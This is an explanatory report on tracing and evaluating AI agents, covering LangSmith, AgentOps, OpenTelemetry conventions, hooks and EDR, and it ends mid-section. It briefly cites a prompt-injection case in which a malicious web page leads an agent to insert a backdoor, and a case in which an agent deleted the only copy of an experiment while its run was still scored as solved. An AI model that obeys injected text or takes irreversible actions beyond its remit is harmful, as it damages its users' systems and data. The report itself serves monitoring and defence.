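# Agent observability tools and endpoint monitoring: what tracing shows about AI agents

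## AI agents and the two ways of monitoring them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through tools and reads the result. Companies use agents to write and test software, search databases, send email and manage calendars. Two kinds of software record what agents do. Observability platforms such as LangSmith and AgentOps record what the user asked, what the model produced, which tools it called and what came back. Security products, most of them designed before agents existed, record which programs started on the computer, which files they opened and which network addresses they contacted.

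### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for developers who build on its coding agent Claude Code, describes the steps of the cycle. The software sends the model a prompt, along with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model returns text, tool calls or both. A tool call is a request for the software to run a function, command or outside service with specified arguments. The software runs each tool and sends the results to the model, which then produces its next output. The cycle repeats until the model returns an output without tool calls, and the user receives that text as the answer.

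In Anthropic's worked example, a one-line request to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts leads to four model outputs and five tool calls. The first output is a call for the software to run the test suite, and three tests fail. The second contains calls to read the source file and the test file. The third contains calls to make an edit and rerun the tests, which now pass. The fourth contains no tool call, only a sentence reporting that the bug is fixed.

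The model can only request actions on the machine, and ordinary software carries them out or refuses them. A developer can block certain tools or require a person's approval for them. When a request is refused, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and usually tries something else. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's Copilot command-line agent, calls the software's part "purely mechanical": it runs what the model requested, then calls the model again, until the model ends the loop.

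GitHub also notes that every call to the model includes the full history, so a web page that a tool fetched at the second step is still in the model's input at the ninth. This makes agents vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that sets out to tidy up some code, searches the web for documentation, reads a page containing a malicious prompt and inserts a backdoor into the program.

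Many tools sit outside the agent's own program, and agents commonly reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, 2026), and its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits. An MCP tool call is a short structured message. The sample message in the announcement of the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) contains the tool's name (search), the argument (otters), and the name and version of the program making the request, but it doesn't identify the task that the search was for.

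### Why the source code does not settle the path

A programmer can find out what a conventional website does when a visitor submits a form by reading the relevant function. Chase (2026), in *In software, the code documents the app. In AI, the traces do*, argues that this no longer works for agents. An agent's code specifies a model, a list of tools and some instructions, but while the program runs, the model chooses which tools to call, in what order, and when to stop. Chase's company, LangChain, sells LangSmith, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but Zheng and colleagues, who have no stake in LangSmith, make the same point. In their example, an agent told to find and fix a bug in a login module might read files, compile code and run tests, and no static analyser (a program that examines code without running it) can determine the sequence beforehand.

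*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much an agent's path varies when it repeats a task. Six models each ran 19 office-style tasks, such as finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting, ten times per task, which produced 1,140 records. The tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models, which chose words with the usual amount of randomness.

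Yagubyan compared the order of tools in two runs by counting the insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one list of tools into the other, dividing by the length of the longer list and subtracting the result from one. Two runs of three calls that differ in a single tool score 0.67. The average was 0.87. For arguments, the score is the number of argument values two calls share, divided by the number of distinct values across both. The average was only 0.69, but this measure penalizes small differences heavily. Two calendar entries with the same date and different titles share one value out of three and score 0.33. The final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time. The argument score was 0.52 for vague tasks, such as helping the user prepare for tomorrow's meetings, and 0.72 for well-specified ones.

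The models in this experiment, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are old, and the exact figures will not carry over to current ones. The general picture probably will, because randomness in the model is not the only source of variation. Real tools also return different results on different days. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that small differences in tool results can send an agent down a different path even under deterministic decoding, in which the model chooses its words without any randomness.

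An agent repeating a task will mostly call the same tools in the same order. The arguments are harder to predict, and they are often what matters for security, since the same command-line tool can run a test suite or upload a password file. Yagubyan found that variation in arguments did no measurable harm to task success (the correlation was 0.12, indistinguishable from zero), but nobody was trying to subvert the agent in that experiment.

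### Telemetry, spans and traces

If the code does not settle what an agent will do, somebody has to record what it did. The vocabulary for such records is older than agents. Telemetry is data that a running system sends out about its own operation, and instrumentation is the code or configuration that makes a program emit it. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, published by an open-source project that maintains common standards for telemetry, distinguishes several forms:

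- A **log** is a message with a timestamp, which need not belong to any particular request.
- A **metric** is a number aggregated over a period, such as requests per second or the share of requests that failed.
- A **span** is the record of a single operation, with its name, its start and end times and further details about it.
- A **trace** is the linked record of all the spans that belong to one request. Each span except the first has a parent, and the first, the root span, covers the request from start to finish.

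Engineers developed tracing because large internet services had become too spread out for anyone to follow. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the problem at Google, where a single web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, each built by a different team. An engineer who noticed slow searches could not tell which service was at fault, and might not know which services had taken part. Dapper built on ideas from earlier systems called Pinpoint, Magpie and X-Trace. It gave every request an identifier and passed it along whenever one program called another. Each program recorded its own span and the span that had called it, and Google could later use these records to reconstruct the tree of calls.

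The same structure fits an agent well. In the test-fixing example, a full trace would have a root span for the request and, beneath it, spans for the four model calls and the five tool calls. (LangSmith and AgentOps each use their own names for these parts.) The content differs greatly, though. Dapper stored the names and timings of the operations that programs called, and by default left out the data they exchanged because it might be private. With an agent, that data is the interesting part, because the names and durations of nine operations would reveal very little about why the model edited one line and not another.

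### Two meanings of "endpoint monitoring"

People compare agent tracing with endpoint monitoring, and the comparison goes wrong easily because "endpoint" has two meanings.

For people who run web services, an endpoint is an address to which other programs send requests. Monitoring it means sending a request at regular intervals and checking that a proper response comes back promptly. Microsoft's *Health Endpoint Monitoring pattern* describes the standard arrangement, in which the monitoring tool checks the response code (200 means success) and measures the delay. Operations staff combine these checks with figures from the service itself. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends focusing on four: latency, traffic, errors and saturation (how close the service is to full capacity).

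Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent how long they have to return a coat. The agent says 60 days, but the correct answer is 30. Because the response arrived within a second with status code 200, the monitoring tool records it as fast and successful, and the error rate does not rise.

Google's guide counts a success code returned with the wrong content as an error, and says that only end-to-end tests will catch it. Microsoft suggests checking the response for an expected phrase. That works for a web page whose correct content is known in advance, but much less well for an agent that words its answer differently nearly every time, as Yagubyan's agents did.

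To a security team, an endpoint is a device such as a laptop, phone or server. Monitoring it means using endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software that watches a device and can stop processes or isolate the machine from the network. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), a White House memorandum that told US agencies to adopt EDR, defined it as continuous monitoring and data collection combined with analysis and automated, rule-based response. Journalists use the looser term "endpoint monitoring" for the same products. FedScoop's report on the memorandum, *OMB provides agencies with guidance on accelerating endpoint detection and response*, referred to agencies' "endpoint monitoring solutions". Security writers who contrast agent tracing with endpoint monitoring intend this second meaning, which this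 report calls EDR from here on.

Network detection and response (NDR) is the counterpart for network traffic. This security software looks for threats in the data that devices send to one another and to the outside world. *What is network detection and response (NDR)?*, an IBM explainer by Badman and Kosinski, says these products rely on unusual behaviour more than on lists of known attacks. The analyst firm Gartner gave the category its current name in 2020, after products that had only analysed traffic became able to act on what they found.

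The Australian Signals Directorate's *Priority logs for SIEM/SOAR ingestion*, government guidance on which records a security team should collect centrally, illustrates what endpoint and network monitoring capture. Its list for endpoint detection and response (EDR) includes program launches, downloads, network addresses and ports, scheduled tasks, changes to system settings and recently run commands. For network equipment, it includes connections a firewall allowed or refused and queries that passed through a web proxy. The EDR list has no entry for prompts or model output, and the closest entry, command history, contains the commands but not the reasons for them.

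### Two records of one run

Three groups use these tools for different purposes. Developers read traces to find out where an agent went wrong. Chase gives the example of an agent that repeats the same failing request five times without learning from the error message, which a developer can see in the trace but not in the code. Operations staff want to know whether the service is up, fast enough and within its capacity. Security teams want to know whether anything on a device or network is behaving like an attack, how far it has spread and how to stop it. These purposes overlap. *AgentOps* (Dong, Lu and Zhu, 2024) argues on safety grounds for tracing agents throughout their life, so that people can spot anomalies and prevent failures. The paper uses "AgentOps" to mean the whole practice of running agents, not the platform of that name.

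For security, the most important distinction is between agent-level and machine-level records. The agent-level record consists of prompts, model outputs, tool calls and tool results as the agent's own software reports them. The machine-level record consists of processes, file accesses and network connections as the operating system or the network observes them. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) stresses this difference between "reported" and "observed" activity. A tool call requesting a shell command does not prove that the command ran. If the command did run and started a second program that opened another file, the agent-level record may not show either event. The machine-level record would show the file being opened, but it might not show for which agent, since several agents can work through the same process.

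More thorough instrumentation helps with this only up to a point. Wong and Chen concede that a developer can put almost any fact into a span. But the span is still the application's record of its own activity, and adding detail doesn't make that record more independent if the application records something incorrectly or someone has tampered with it.

In the backdoor example, the two records capture different parts of the same event. Zheng and colleagues write that an application monitor shows a successful call to execute a script, that a system monitor shows a command shell writing to a file, and that both are "effectively blind" to the attack. That last claim seems too strong, because a trace that keeps tool results also contains the text of the malicious web page, and a person who reads the whole trace can find the instruction that caused the trouble. The machine-level record doesn't contain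 this text in readable form unless someone has arranged to capture it, but it can establish that the write took place. When an agent calls a model hosted by another company, the local trace shows the request and the reply, but neither record shows what happened on the provider's computers in between.

Which facts about an agent's behaviour, then, appear only in the agent-level record, which only in the machine-level record, and which in neither?

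## What an agent trace contains and how it is collected

An agent trace contains only what someone set it up to record. Two companies that monitor the same agent can get quite different records if one adds code to the agent's program and the other copies the traffic sent to the model provider. The platforms differ less in how they organize the data, although each has its own names for the parts.

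### LangSmith's runs, traces and threads

In LangSmith, a run is the record of one step, such as a model call, a tool call or a document search. LangChain likens a run to a span in OpenTelemetry. The runs that serve one user request share a trace ID and together form a trace. Each further message from the user starts a new trace, and LangSmith joins the traces into a thread if the developer's code attaches the same thread_id to each. Without a thread_id, a follow-up question looks like a separate request that begins in the middle of a conversation.

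A thread preserves the nesting of runs within each trace. LangSmith can also flatten a thread into a trajectory, a single list of the messages from the user, the model and the tools, in the order they first appeared. The trajectory is much easier to read because it lists each message only once. In a long thread, the user's opening message appears many times, because the agent sends the whole history to the model at every call. However, the trajectory no longer shows how the runs were nested.

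LangSmith limits a trace to 25,000 runs and rejects any that arrive after that. An agent that produces one model call and one tool call per step would reach the limit after about 12,500 steps, or sooner if its framework adds runs for minor jobs such as formatting prompts. A customer-service agent won't come close to the limit, but a team of coding agents that works on one request for days might reach it. The trace would then lack the end of the job, which is often the part a developer needs.

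Developers can also label runs with tags, which are plain strings such as "refunds", and metadata, which consists of named values such as the agent's version. Feedback is a score for a single run, either a number or a category, given by a person or an automated evaluator.

LangSmith groups traces by agent and then by environment (Production, Staging, Development or Local), so that a search for what customers experienced does not return a developer's tests. Older workspaces and self-hosted installations group traces into projects instead. The session_id field, left over from that arrangement, can confuse people who write their own queries, because in some of LangSmith's APIs it identifies the storage for an environment, not a conversation. The thread_id field identifies the conversation.

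### AgentOps's sessions and spans

AgentOps groups everything in one execution into a session and sorts the spans inside it by kind. An agent span covers one agent, a workflow span covers a group of related operations, and an operation span covers a single function. Below these are LLM spans for model calls and tool spans for tool calls. According to AgentOps' *Core Concepts*, an LLM span contains the messages, the model's name, the token counts and an estimated cost, while a tool span contains the tool's name, input, output and duration.

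The agent level is useful when several agents work together, because it groups each model call under the agent that made it. This requires the developer to declare the agents in the code. The documentation's diagram includes a model call directly under the session, marked as belonging to no specific agent.

The boundaries of a session are less clear. AgentOps defines a session in one place as a single user interaction and in another as one execution of the program. The two definitions are equivalent for a script that answers one question and exits, but not for a server that answers customers all week, because by default the library opens a session when the program starts, assigns every event to it and closes it when the program stops. A developer who wants one record per customer has to turn off the automatic session and start each one in code. AgentOps has also deprecated its start_session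 command in favour of start_trace, which brings its vocabulary closer to that of other platforms.

The main view on the AgentOps dashboard is the waterfall. Its left side shows model calls, tool calls and errors as bars on a time axis. Its right side shows the details of the bar the developer selects, including the exact prompt and reply of a model call. AgentOps also advertises "session replays", which step through recorded events without running the agent again. Yagubyan's results suggest that a new run would often differ, at least in its arguments.

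AgentOps also collects the operating system, the versions of Python and of its own library, an anonymized host name and the ID of the process that runs the agent, unless developers switch this off. These details mostly help explain why an agent fails on one computer and works on another. They don't show which files the agent opened. An investigator could use the process ID to match a session to the operating system's own records, but would need to know which machine the agent ran on, and the anonymized host name makes that harder.

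### AgentOps the product and AgentOps the practice

In November 2024, Dong and colleagues called the wider practice "AgentOps", after DevOps, the practice of managing software development and operation together. They surveyed the tools then available and classified the artifacts and data that developers should trace over an agent's life, offering this taxonomy as a template for new monitoring systems.

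The taxonomy is based on existing tools, so it is more useful as a picture of the field in late 2024 than as an independent standard for what a trace needs. Anything missing from every tool at the time would tend to be missing from the taxonomy too. MCP, which now carries a large share of agents' tool calls, came out in the same month as the paper.

Development of the product seems to have slowed. GitHub data copied in May 2026 by ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the Python library as active (not archived), with the last code change on 19 March. Gitpedia, which also republishes GitHub data, listed the latest release at the end of May as version 0.4.21, from 29 August 2025. Nine months is a long gap between releases for a library that has to keep up with changes in other companies' software. The hosted dashboard can change without a new library release, so the company may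 still be improving the service.

### A worked example

The shop's agent told a customer 60 days instead of 30. Suppose the customer had asked how long they had to return the coat in order 5120. The agent called its model three times and, between those calls, used one tool to fetch the order and another to fetch the returns policy for a country.

Model providers bill by the token, a chunk of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. If the provider charges $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output, the trace might look like this:

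```
Request: returns question                          $0.04575
├── Model call 1     2,000 in    150 out           $0.00825
├── Tool: get_order(order_id="5120")
├── Model call 2     3,500 in    200 out           $0.01350
├── Tool: get_return_policy(country="US")
└── Model call 3     6,000 in    400 out           $0.02400
```

The five calls are children of the root span. LangSmith would store the six spans as runs in one trace, and a follow-up question about a pair of shoes would start a second trace in the same thread. The total cost is

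(2,000 + 3,500 + 6,000) × $3 / 1,000,000 + (150 + 200 + 400) × $15 / 1,000,000 = $0.0345 + $0.01125 = $0.04575.

Model call 3 accounts for more than half of this, mostly because its input contains everything that came before. A developer can also estimate the length of the tool results from the token counts. Model call 2 had 3,500 tokens of input, of which 2,000 were the input to call 1 and 150 were its output, so the order record took up about 1,350. By the same subtraction, the returns policy took up about 2,300. The order record cost more despite being shorter, because the model read it twice and the policy only once. Its 2 × 1,350 tokens came to $0.0081, against $0.0069 for the policy. A developer who wanted a cheaper agent would do well to trim the order record first.

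Many providers charge less for input they have cached from an earlier call, so a platform that multiplies all input tokens by one price will overestimate the cost.

A developer finds the mistake by working backwards from the answer. The output of model call 3 gives 60 days, as does the policy in its input, so the model read the policy correctly. The policy came from get_return_policy, whose span contains the argument "US" and the American policy, so the tool did what the model requested. But the order went to Ireland, where customers have 30 days. The wrong country first appears in the output of model call 2.

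The developer can then open the input of that call to see what information the model had. If the order record includes the Irish address, the model made the error, and a clearer description of the tool might prevent it. If the record has no country, the model guessed, and the order tool needs fixing.

All six spans in this trace would have the status "success", so a search for failed spans would not return it. A developer would have no reason to open it until the customer complained or an evaluation flagged the answer.

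### Collection points

The example assumes the recording software captured every step with its inputs and outputs. Whether it does so depends mainly on where the developer or company placed it.

| Collection point | What it captures | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framework integration | Model and tool calls made through supported libraries | The developer's own functions, unsupported libraries |
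| Decorators in code | Arguments, results and duration of each function the developer marks | Unmarked functions, and what goes on inside marked ones |
| Gateway | Every model request and reply that passes through it | Tool activity, except as text sent back to the model; traffic on other routes |
| Hooks | Tool calls, commands and file paths, in some cases before the action | Events that the agent's vendor does not expose |
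| Local log files | Whatever the vendor's software writes to disk | Whatever it leaves out |
| Tracing by the model provider | Model responses, tool calls and subagents on the provider's service | The customer's own program, other providers' models |

**Framework integration** takes the least work. A framework is a library that provides a ready-made agent loop. LangSmith has integrations for the frameworks LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI, and for the OpenAI and Anthropic libraries. AgentOps' *Introduction* describes its setup as "just two lines of code", one to import the library and one to start it. The library then looks for installed model-provider packages and instruments their calls.

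The trace leaves out any code the developer wrote outside those packages. Suppose that in the coat example the wrong country came from a short function in the shop's own code, not from the model, because the function fills in "US" whenever a country is missing. An integration might record the model's request with no country in it and the American policy that came back, but not the step that added the country.

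Decorators can close that gap. A decorator is a line above a function that changes how the function runs, in this case by recording each call to it. LangSmith's decorator, @traceable, works on any function. LangSmith also lets developers trace a block of code or construct a trace by hand. AgentOps has separate decorators for agents, workflows, operations, tools and guardrails (checks on what goes into or comes out of an agent). For an operation, it records the arguments, the return value, the duration and whether the function succeeded.

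Developers have to choose which functions to trace before anything goes wrong, and they tend to mark the ones they already suspect. The span records only the function's inputs and outputs, so for a shell command it can hold the command's text and output but not the files the command opened. The cost that AgentOps records for a tool is entered by the developer in the decorator, for example as $0.01 per call, rather than measured.

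A **gateway** is a server between the agent and the model provider. The agent sends its requests to the gateway, which passes them on and can keep a copy. This works for an agent in any programming language, provided that the agent can reach models only through the gateway. A gateway also lets a company act on the traffic. Future AGI, a competitor of AgentOps, points out that AgentOps cannot limit spending or send simple requests to a cheaper model, because it does not stand between the agent and the provider. Future AGI also concedes that when a company uses a gateway with AgentOps, the trace ends up in AgentOps and the cost data in the gateway, and nothing joins them by default. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), on the blog of the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, describes how TrueFoundry's gateway exports its traces in OpenTelemetry's format. A company can then load both records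 into one system.

Since agents send the full history with every model call, a gateway also receives tool requests and results as text, but only in the form the agent's software sends them. If the software cuts a tool's output from 10,000 lines to 200 before the next model call, the gateway receives only the 200 lines. It also doesn't receive the tool's start and end times, and it gets no result if the agent stops before calling the model again.

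**Hooks** suit companies that use an agent they did not write. The agent starts an outside program at fixed points in its loop and passes it a description of what is happening. Elastic, which sells search and security software, collected tool calls this way from its own developers' machines. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a script of about 280 lines for the coding agent Cursor. Cursor runs the script when a session starts or ends, before and after each shell command and each MCP call, before the agent reads a file, after it edits one, and when a subagent starts or stops.

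In the two months after the rollout, Elastic logged more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, which surprised the staff, who had expected a coding agent to mostly run commands. They also counted more than 300 different MCP servers (programs that offer tools through the protocol), 86% of which had only one or two users. The company's earlier list of these servers included only those that people had remembered to mention.

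For some events, Cursor waits for the script to return "allow", "deny" or "ask". A company could use this to block actions, but Elastic chose only to monitor them. Its script returns "allow" before it does anything else, so a logging fault can't hold up a developer, though it does leave a gap in the log.

Elastic also found two problems that can keep deployed Cursor hooks from recording anything. Cursor splits the hook script's path at spaces, so a script in a folder with a space in its name never runs, and no error appears. Cursor also reads its hook settings only at startup, so although Elastic's deployment tool reported success on every machine, no events arrived until people restarted the editor.

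These logs record the command line, file path and tool name, along with the user, machine and model, but not prompts, model responses or file contents. Elastic left the content out partly to reassure its engineers, but the events that Cursor exposes also limit what Elastic can log. Elastic acknowledges that an agent controlled by a prompt injection would show up "only through its actions". In the backdoor example, Elastic would have a record of the edit to the program but not of the web page that prompted it.

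Some agents also keep **local log files**, such as a transcript of each session, on the user's disk. A separate program can collect these files without changing the agent, as Uber's sensor does. Transcripts can include the prompts and replies that Elastic's hooks lack, but the agent's vendor decides what they contain and can change their format with any update.

**Tracing by the model provider** needs no collection software. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes how this works for agents that run on OpenAI's own service, where tracing is on by default. A session contains turns, and each turn has a trace of agent spans, "generation" spans for model responses, and tool spans. Customers can download traces in OpenTelemetry's format, but they have to request them because the service doesn't send them to other platforms automatically. OpenAI builds each trace after the turn has ended, so customers can't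 use it to stop an agent partway through a turn, although a separate stream of live events shows progress.

OpenAI gives the figures from a real session. A root agent started two subagents, one to run a command and one to fetch documents, and the whole turn took 1 minute and 37 seconds. The trace has 3 agent spans, 11 generation spans and 10 tool spans:

| Agent | Model responses | Tool calls | Input tokens | Output tokens |
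| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Root agent | 6 | 6 | 126,390 | 1,567 |
| Subagent A | 2 | 1 | 34,075 | 465 |
| Subagent B | 3 | 3 | 89,304 | 667 |
| All | 11 | 10 | 249,769 | 2,699 |

Almost 99% of the tokens are input. At the prices in the coat example, and with no discount for cached input, the turn would cost about $0.79, including 4 cents for output. As in the small example, most of the money goes on resending the history, but here the share is even larger. OpenAI warns that its counts can change as more usage data comes in and are not a final bill, and that a blank means an unknown number of tokens, not zero.

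In the same session, the dashboard shows an ordinary tool's call in one panel and its result in another. For MCP tools, the response appears in the call panel, and the result panel can be empty. A developer who checks only the result panel could conclude that a working tool had returned nothing.

Provider tracing covers only the provider's part of the job. If the shop's program changed the country before sending the request, OpenAI's trace would begin after the change. A company that uses models from three providers will also have three sets of traces, each with its own arrangement of sessions and panels.

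### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

Elastic had a small version of this problem with its own logs. Its first script stored each event as Cursor delivered it, so the text of a shell command appeared in one of two fields, depending on the event type. This made the logs very hard to search until staff copied the important values into fields with fixed names. Setting common field names for a whole industry is the job of a standard.

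OpenTelemetry has long had a common format for sending telemetry, the OpenTelemetry Protocol (OTLP), which OpenAI's export uses. Programs that use OTLP can still give the same field different names, such as "model" in one and "llm_name" in another, and both will send valid OTLP. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions are agreed names for operations and fields, and one set covers generative AI.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines an invoke_agent span for a call to an agent. It also lists the operations execute_tool, for a tool call, and chat, for a model call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that the name of a model-call span combine the operation with the model's name. Under these conventions, the coat trace would have an invoke_agent span at the root, with three chat spans and two execute_tool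 spans beneath it.

Every invoke_agent span must include the operation type and the model provider, as well as the error type if an error occurred. It must also include the agent's name, its version and a conversation identifier if they are available. Token counts are "recommended". Messages and the agent's standing instructions are "opt-in", so the software leaves them out unless someone turns them on.

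So a trace can follow the conventions fully and still be useless for finding the wrong country, because it would have six spans with the right names, times and token counts but no messages. The conventions leave messages out by default for the same reason Google left message data out of Dapper, which is that prompts and replies are full of private and commercial information. LangSmith's integrations and AgentOps record inputs and outputs by default. Wang describes an intermediate option in the conventions, an event that can carry the full content separately from the main trace, although not every programming language supports it yet. He recommends that companies write down who may read the content and where it may go before they start recording it.

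The conversation identifier, gen_ai.conversation.id, serves the same purpose on any platform as thread_id does in LangSmith. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, an issue report by developers of the web publishing system Drupal, proposes using this identifier in place of undocumented tag prefixes. Drupal's AI modules marked related calls with these prefixes, and each dashboard or debugging tool had to decode them for itself. One change introduced a new prefix that no existing tool could read.

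Honeycomb, a monitoring company, uses the same name for the identifier as OpenTelemetry but requires it on every span in a conversation, while OpenTelemetry requires it only when available. A program can therefore follow the OpenTelemetry standard and still produce spans that Honeycomb cannot group.

The conventions also cover MCP. The sample MCP message described earlier contained a search for otters but nothing about the task behind it. OpenTelemetry addresses this as Dapper did, by sending the trace's identifier along with the call so that the spans on both sides can be linked. It sends the identifier in a format called W3C Trace Context. This works only if both sides support it, and Wang cautions that not every MCP implementation does.

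The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, has compiled the version history. Version 1.37 replaced the field gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name. Version 1.39 added MCP. Version 1.41 required the name of an execute_tool span to include the tool's name, and split invoke_agent spans into one type for agents on a remote service and another for agents inside the calling program. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing instrumentation to keep producing the old fields by default and to switch to the new ones only when a user sets an option. Two libraries that follow the conventions can therefore store the provider's name in different fields, and a search on one field will miss the data stored under the other.

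In 2026 OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to a separate repository, which it created on 5 May (OpenTelemetry, 2026). OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the old page, directs readers there, and its *Gen AI*, the old list of fields, now marks each entry "Moved". Wang dates the move to June and explains that the core project marks the old definitions as deprecated only because they have moved. Wang also reports that on 21 August the new repository still listed its status as "Development" and had no official release.

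Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, wrongly reported on 22 June that OpenTelemetry had stabilized the conventions that month and established the first formal standard. The article's summary also lists gen_ai.system as a current field, although version 1.37 of the conventions had already replaced it. Anyone who builds searches or alerts on these field names should check the conventions' repository and the version their own software produces.

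### The market

LangSmith opened to a limited group of testers in July 2023 and to everyone in February 2024 (MoveTheNeedle.news, *LangChain raises $300m in Series C to expand its AI agent platform*, 2026). LangChain now counts more than 7,000 organizations among its users (EconoTimes, *LangChain Secures $300 Million Series C at $3 Billion Valuation*, 2026), and in November 2026 it raised money at more than twice its valuation of a year earlier (Dina, *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG*, 2026). Its competitors include the open-source platforms Langfuse and Phoenix, Weave from Weights & Biases, and the general monitoring companies Datadog and Splunk. Larger companies bought several of the specialists in 2026. ClickHouse (2026), a database company, acquired Langfuse in January, and Langfuse's founders promised that it would stay open source (*Langfuse joins ClickHouse*,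 2026). In March, Gazit made the same promise for OpenLLMetry, his company's widely used instrumentation library (*Traceloop is joining ServiceNow*, 2026). Cisco, which owns Splunk, announced in April that it intended to buy Galileo and has since done so (Lin, *Splunk Observability + Galileo*). In August, Dynatrace (2026) agreed to pay $915 million for Arize, the maker of Phoenix, subject to regulatory approval. Datadog, a direct competitor of Dynatrace, was among Arize's investors (NAND Research, *Dynatrace Arize Acquisition*). Arize (2026) expects the monitoring of AI and of ordinary software to become one market. ServiceNow, Cisco and Dynatrace were all buying evaluation as well as tracing, since a company with thousands of traces a day needs software to find the ones in which the agent told a customer 60 days.

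## How platforms evaluate traces

The trace of the coat request contains everything a developer needs to find the mistake, but nothing in it marks the answer as wrong. Tracing software only records what an agent did. To assess how well the agent did it, platforms use evaluators, which are people, programs or models that read all or part of a trace and attach a score.

### Offline and online evaluation

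In **offline evaluation**, developers assemble a dataset of test cases, run the agent on each one and score the results before release. A test case usually pairs an input with a reference output, an example of a good result. LangChain's *Evaluation concepts* suggests starting with 10 to 20 handwritten test cases. **Online evaluation** scores live traces, which have no reference output because nobody has yet worked out the right answer to the customer's question.

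An offline test case for the coat would contain an order shipped to Ireland and the reference answer "30 days", so even a crude evaluator would catch an answer of 60. An online evaluator has only the trace, so it can check whether the answer is polite, on topic and consistent with the policy the agent fetched. The 60-day answer passes all three checks because the agent fetched the American policy and reported it accurately.

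Offline tests have the opposite weakness, since they cover only situations that somebody thought to include. If every order in the dataset went to an American address, the faulty agent would pass. Developers can reduce this problem by adding live failures to the dataset. They can also backtest a new version by running it on past requests from real users, as LangChain's *Evaluation types* describes.

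The scores come from four main sources:

- A **code check** is ordinary program logic that gives the same verdict every time and costs almost nothing to run. It might confirm that the agent called every tool on a list. The coat trace would pass that check, but it would fail one that compared the country in get_return_policy with the delivery address.
- An **LLM judge** is a language model that receives an output or a trace, along with written criteria, and returns a score. It can assess things that are hard to program, such as tone or whether a reply addresses the question.
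- In **human annotation**, reviewers work through a queue of traces and score each against a rubric, or compare two outputs side by side.
- **User feedback** consists of ratings and complaints. It costs little, but users can only report problems they notice. A customer who hears "60 days" has no reason to complain until the shop refuses the coat on day 45.

Platforms then combine many scores into one figure, which can hide rare failures. Splunk scores each evaluation from 0 to 1, counts 0.5 or more as a pass by default, and flags an agent when fewer than 80% of its evaluations on a metric pass. Suppose the shop's agent handles 2,000 requests a day and gets 10 wrong. Even if the judge scored every request correctly, 99.5% of the evaluations would pass and Splunk would not flag the agent.

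### Answer, step or trajectory

An evaluator can score the final answer, a single step or the whole trajectory (all the steps in order). In the coat example, neither the final answer nor the last model call looks wrong by itself. An evaluator that scored the second model call against its input could detect that the country was wrong, if the order record contained the address. An evaluator that read the whole trajectory would have the same evidence but would have to find it among all the other steps.

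*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this evidence matters. It compared several automated judges, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 personal-assistant tasks with 2,586 criteria that people had already labelled as met or unmet. The judges were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a judge finds most failures and raises few false alarms. Autorubric, which received only the agent's final response, scored 0.65. Sauron, the researchers' own system, searches both the trace and the data the agent left behind, and it scored 0.96. The two judges differ in other ways too, but removing Sauron's access to the trace in a smaller test lowered its F1 by 0.15.

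Another experiment paired runs containing planted faults with clean versions of the same runs. Autorubric, working from the response alone, flagged 51% of the faulty runs and 68% of the clean ones, which is worse than chance. With the full trace, it flagged 84% of the faulty runs and 13% of the clean ones. Sauron flagged 97% and 2%, respectively.

The trace was not enough to detect every fault, however. In one group of runs, the agent tried to save a change but the stored data stayed the same. Even with the full trace, Autorubric flagged the clean versions of these runs more often than the faulty ones. Sauron caught every fault in this group, with no false alarms, by comparing the agent's actions with the stored data.

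Scoring only the outcome can also miss harm done along the way. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The project built successfully, so the automatic check scored the run as solved. The paper's audit of 2,518 runs found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible.

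### From an alert to a regression test

*Introducing LangSmith Engine* (Tannyhill, 2026) gives an invented but realistic example of how a team might use LangSmith to deal with a failure. Some customers who ask a support agent about cancelling a subscription only want to know their options, but the agent tries to cancel it anyway.

Response times are normal, so a latency alert does not trigger. The signs of trouble are low scores from online evaluators and negative user feedback. LangSmith can send an alert when a feedback score crosses a threshold, but only if someone has already set up the alert and an evaluator that produces the score.

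The failing traces show that the problem affects 12% of the week's support sessions and began four days ago, around the time of a new release. In each trace, a developer can compare the customer's question with the tool call that followed. It turns out that the tool's description doesn't make clear when the agent should use it.

The developer turns failing traces into test cases by copying them into an offline dataset and replacing the bad outputs with criteria for a correct one, such as "explains the options and does not call the cancellation tool". Adding cases where the customer does want to cancel would be wise, because otherwise an agent that never cancelled anything would pass.

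**Changed agent.** The developer rewrites the tool description.

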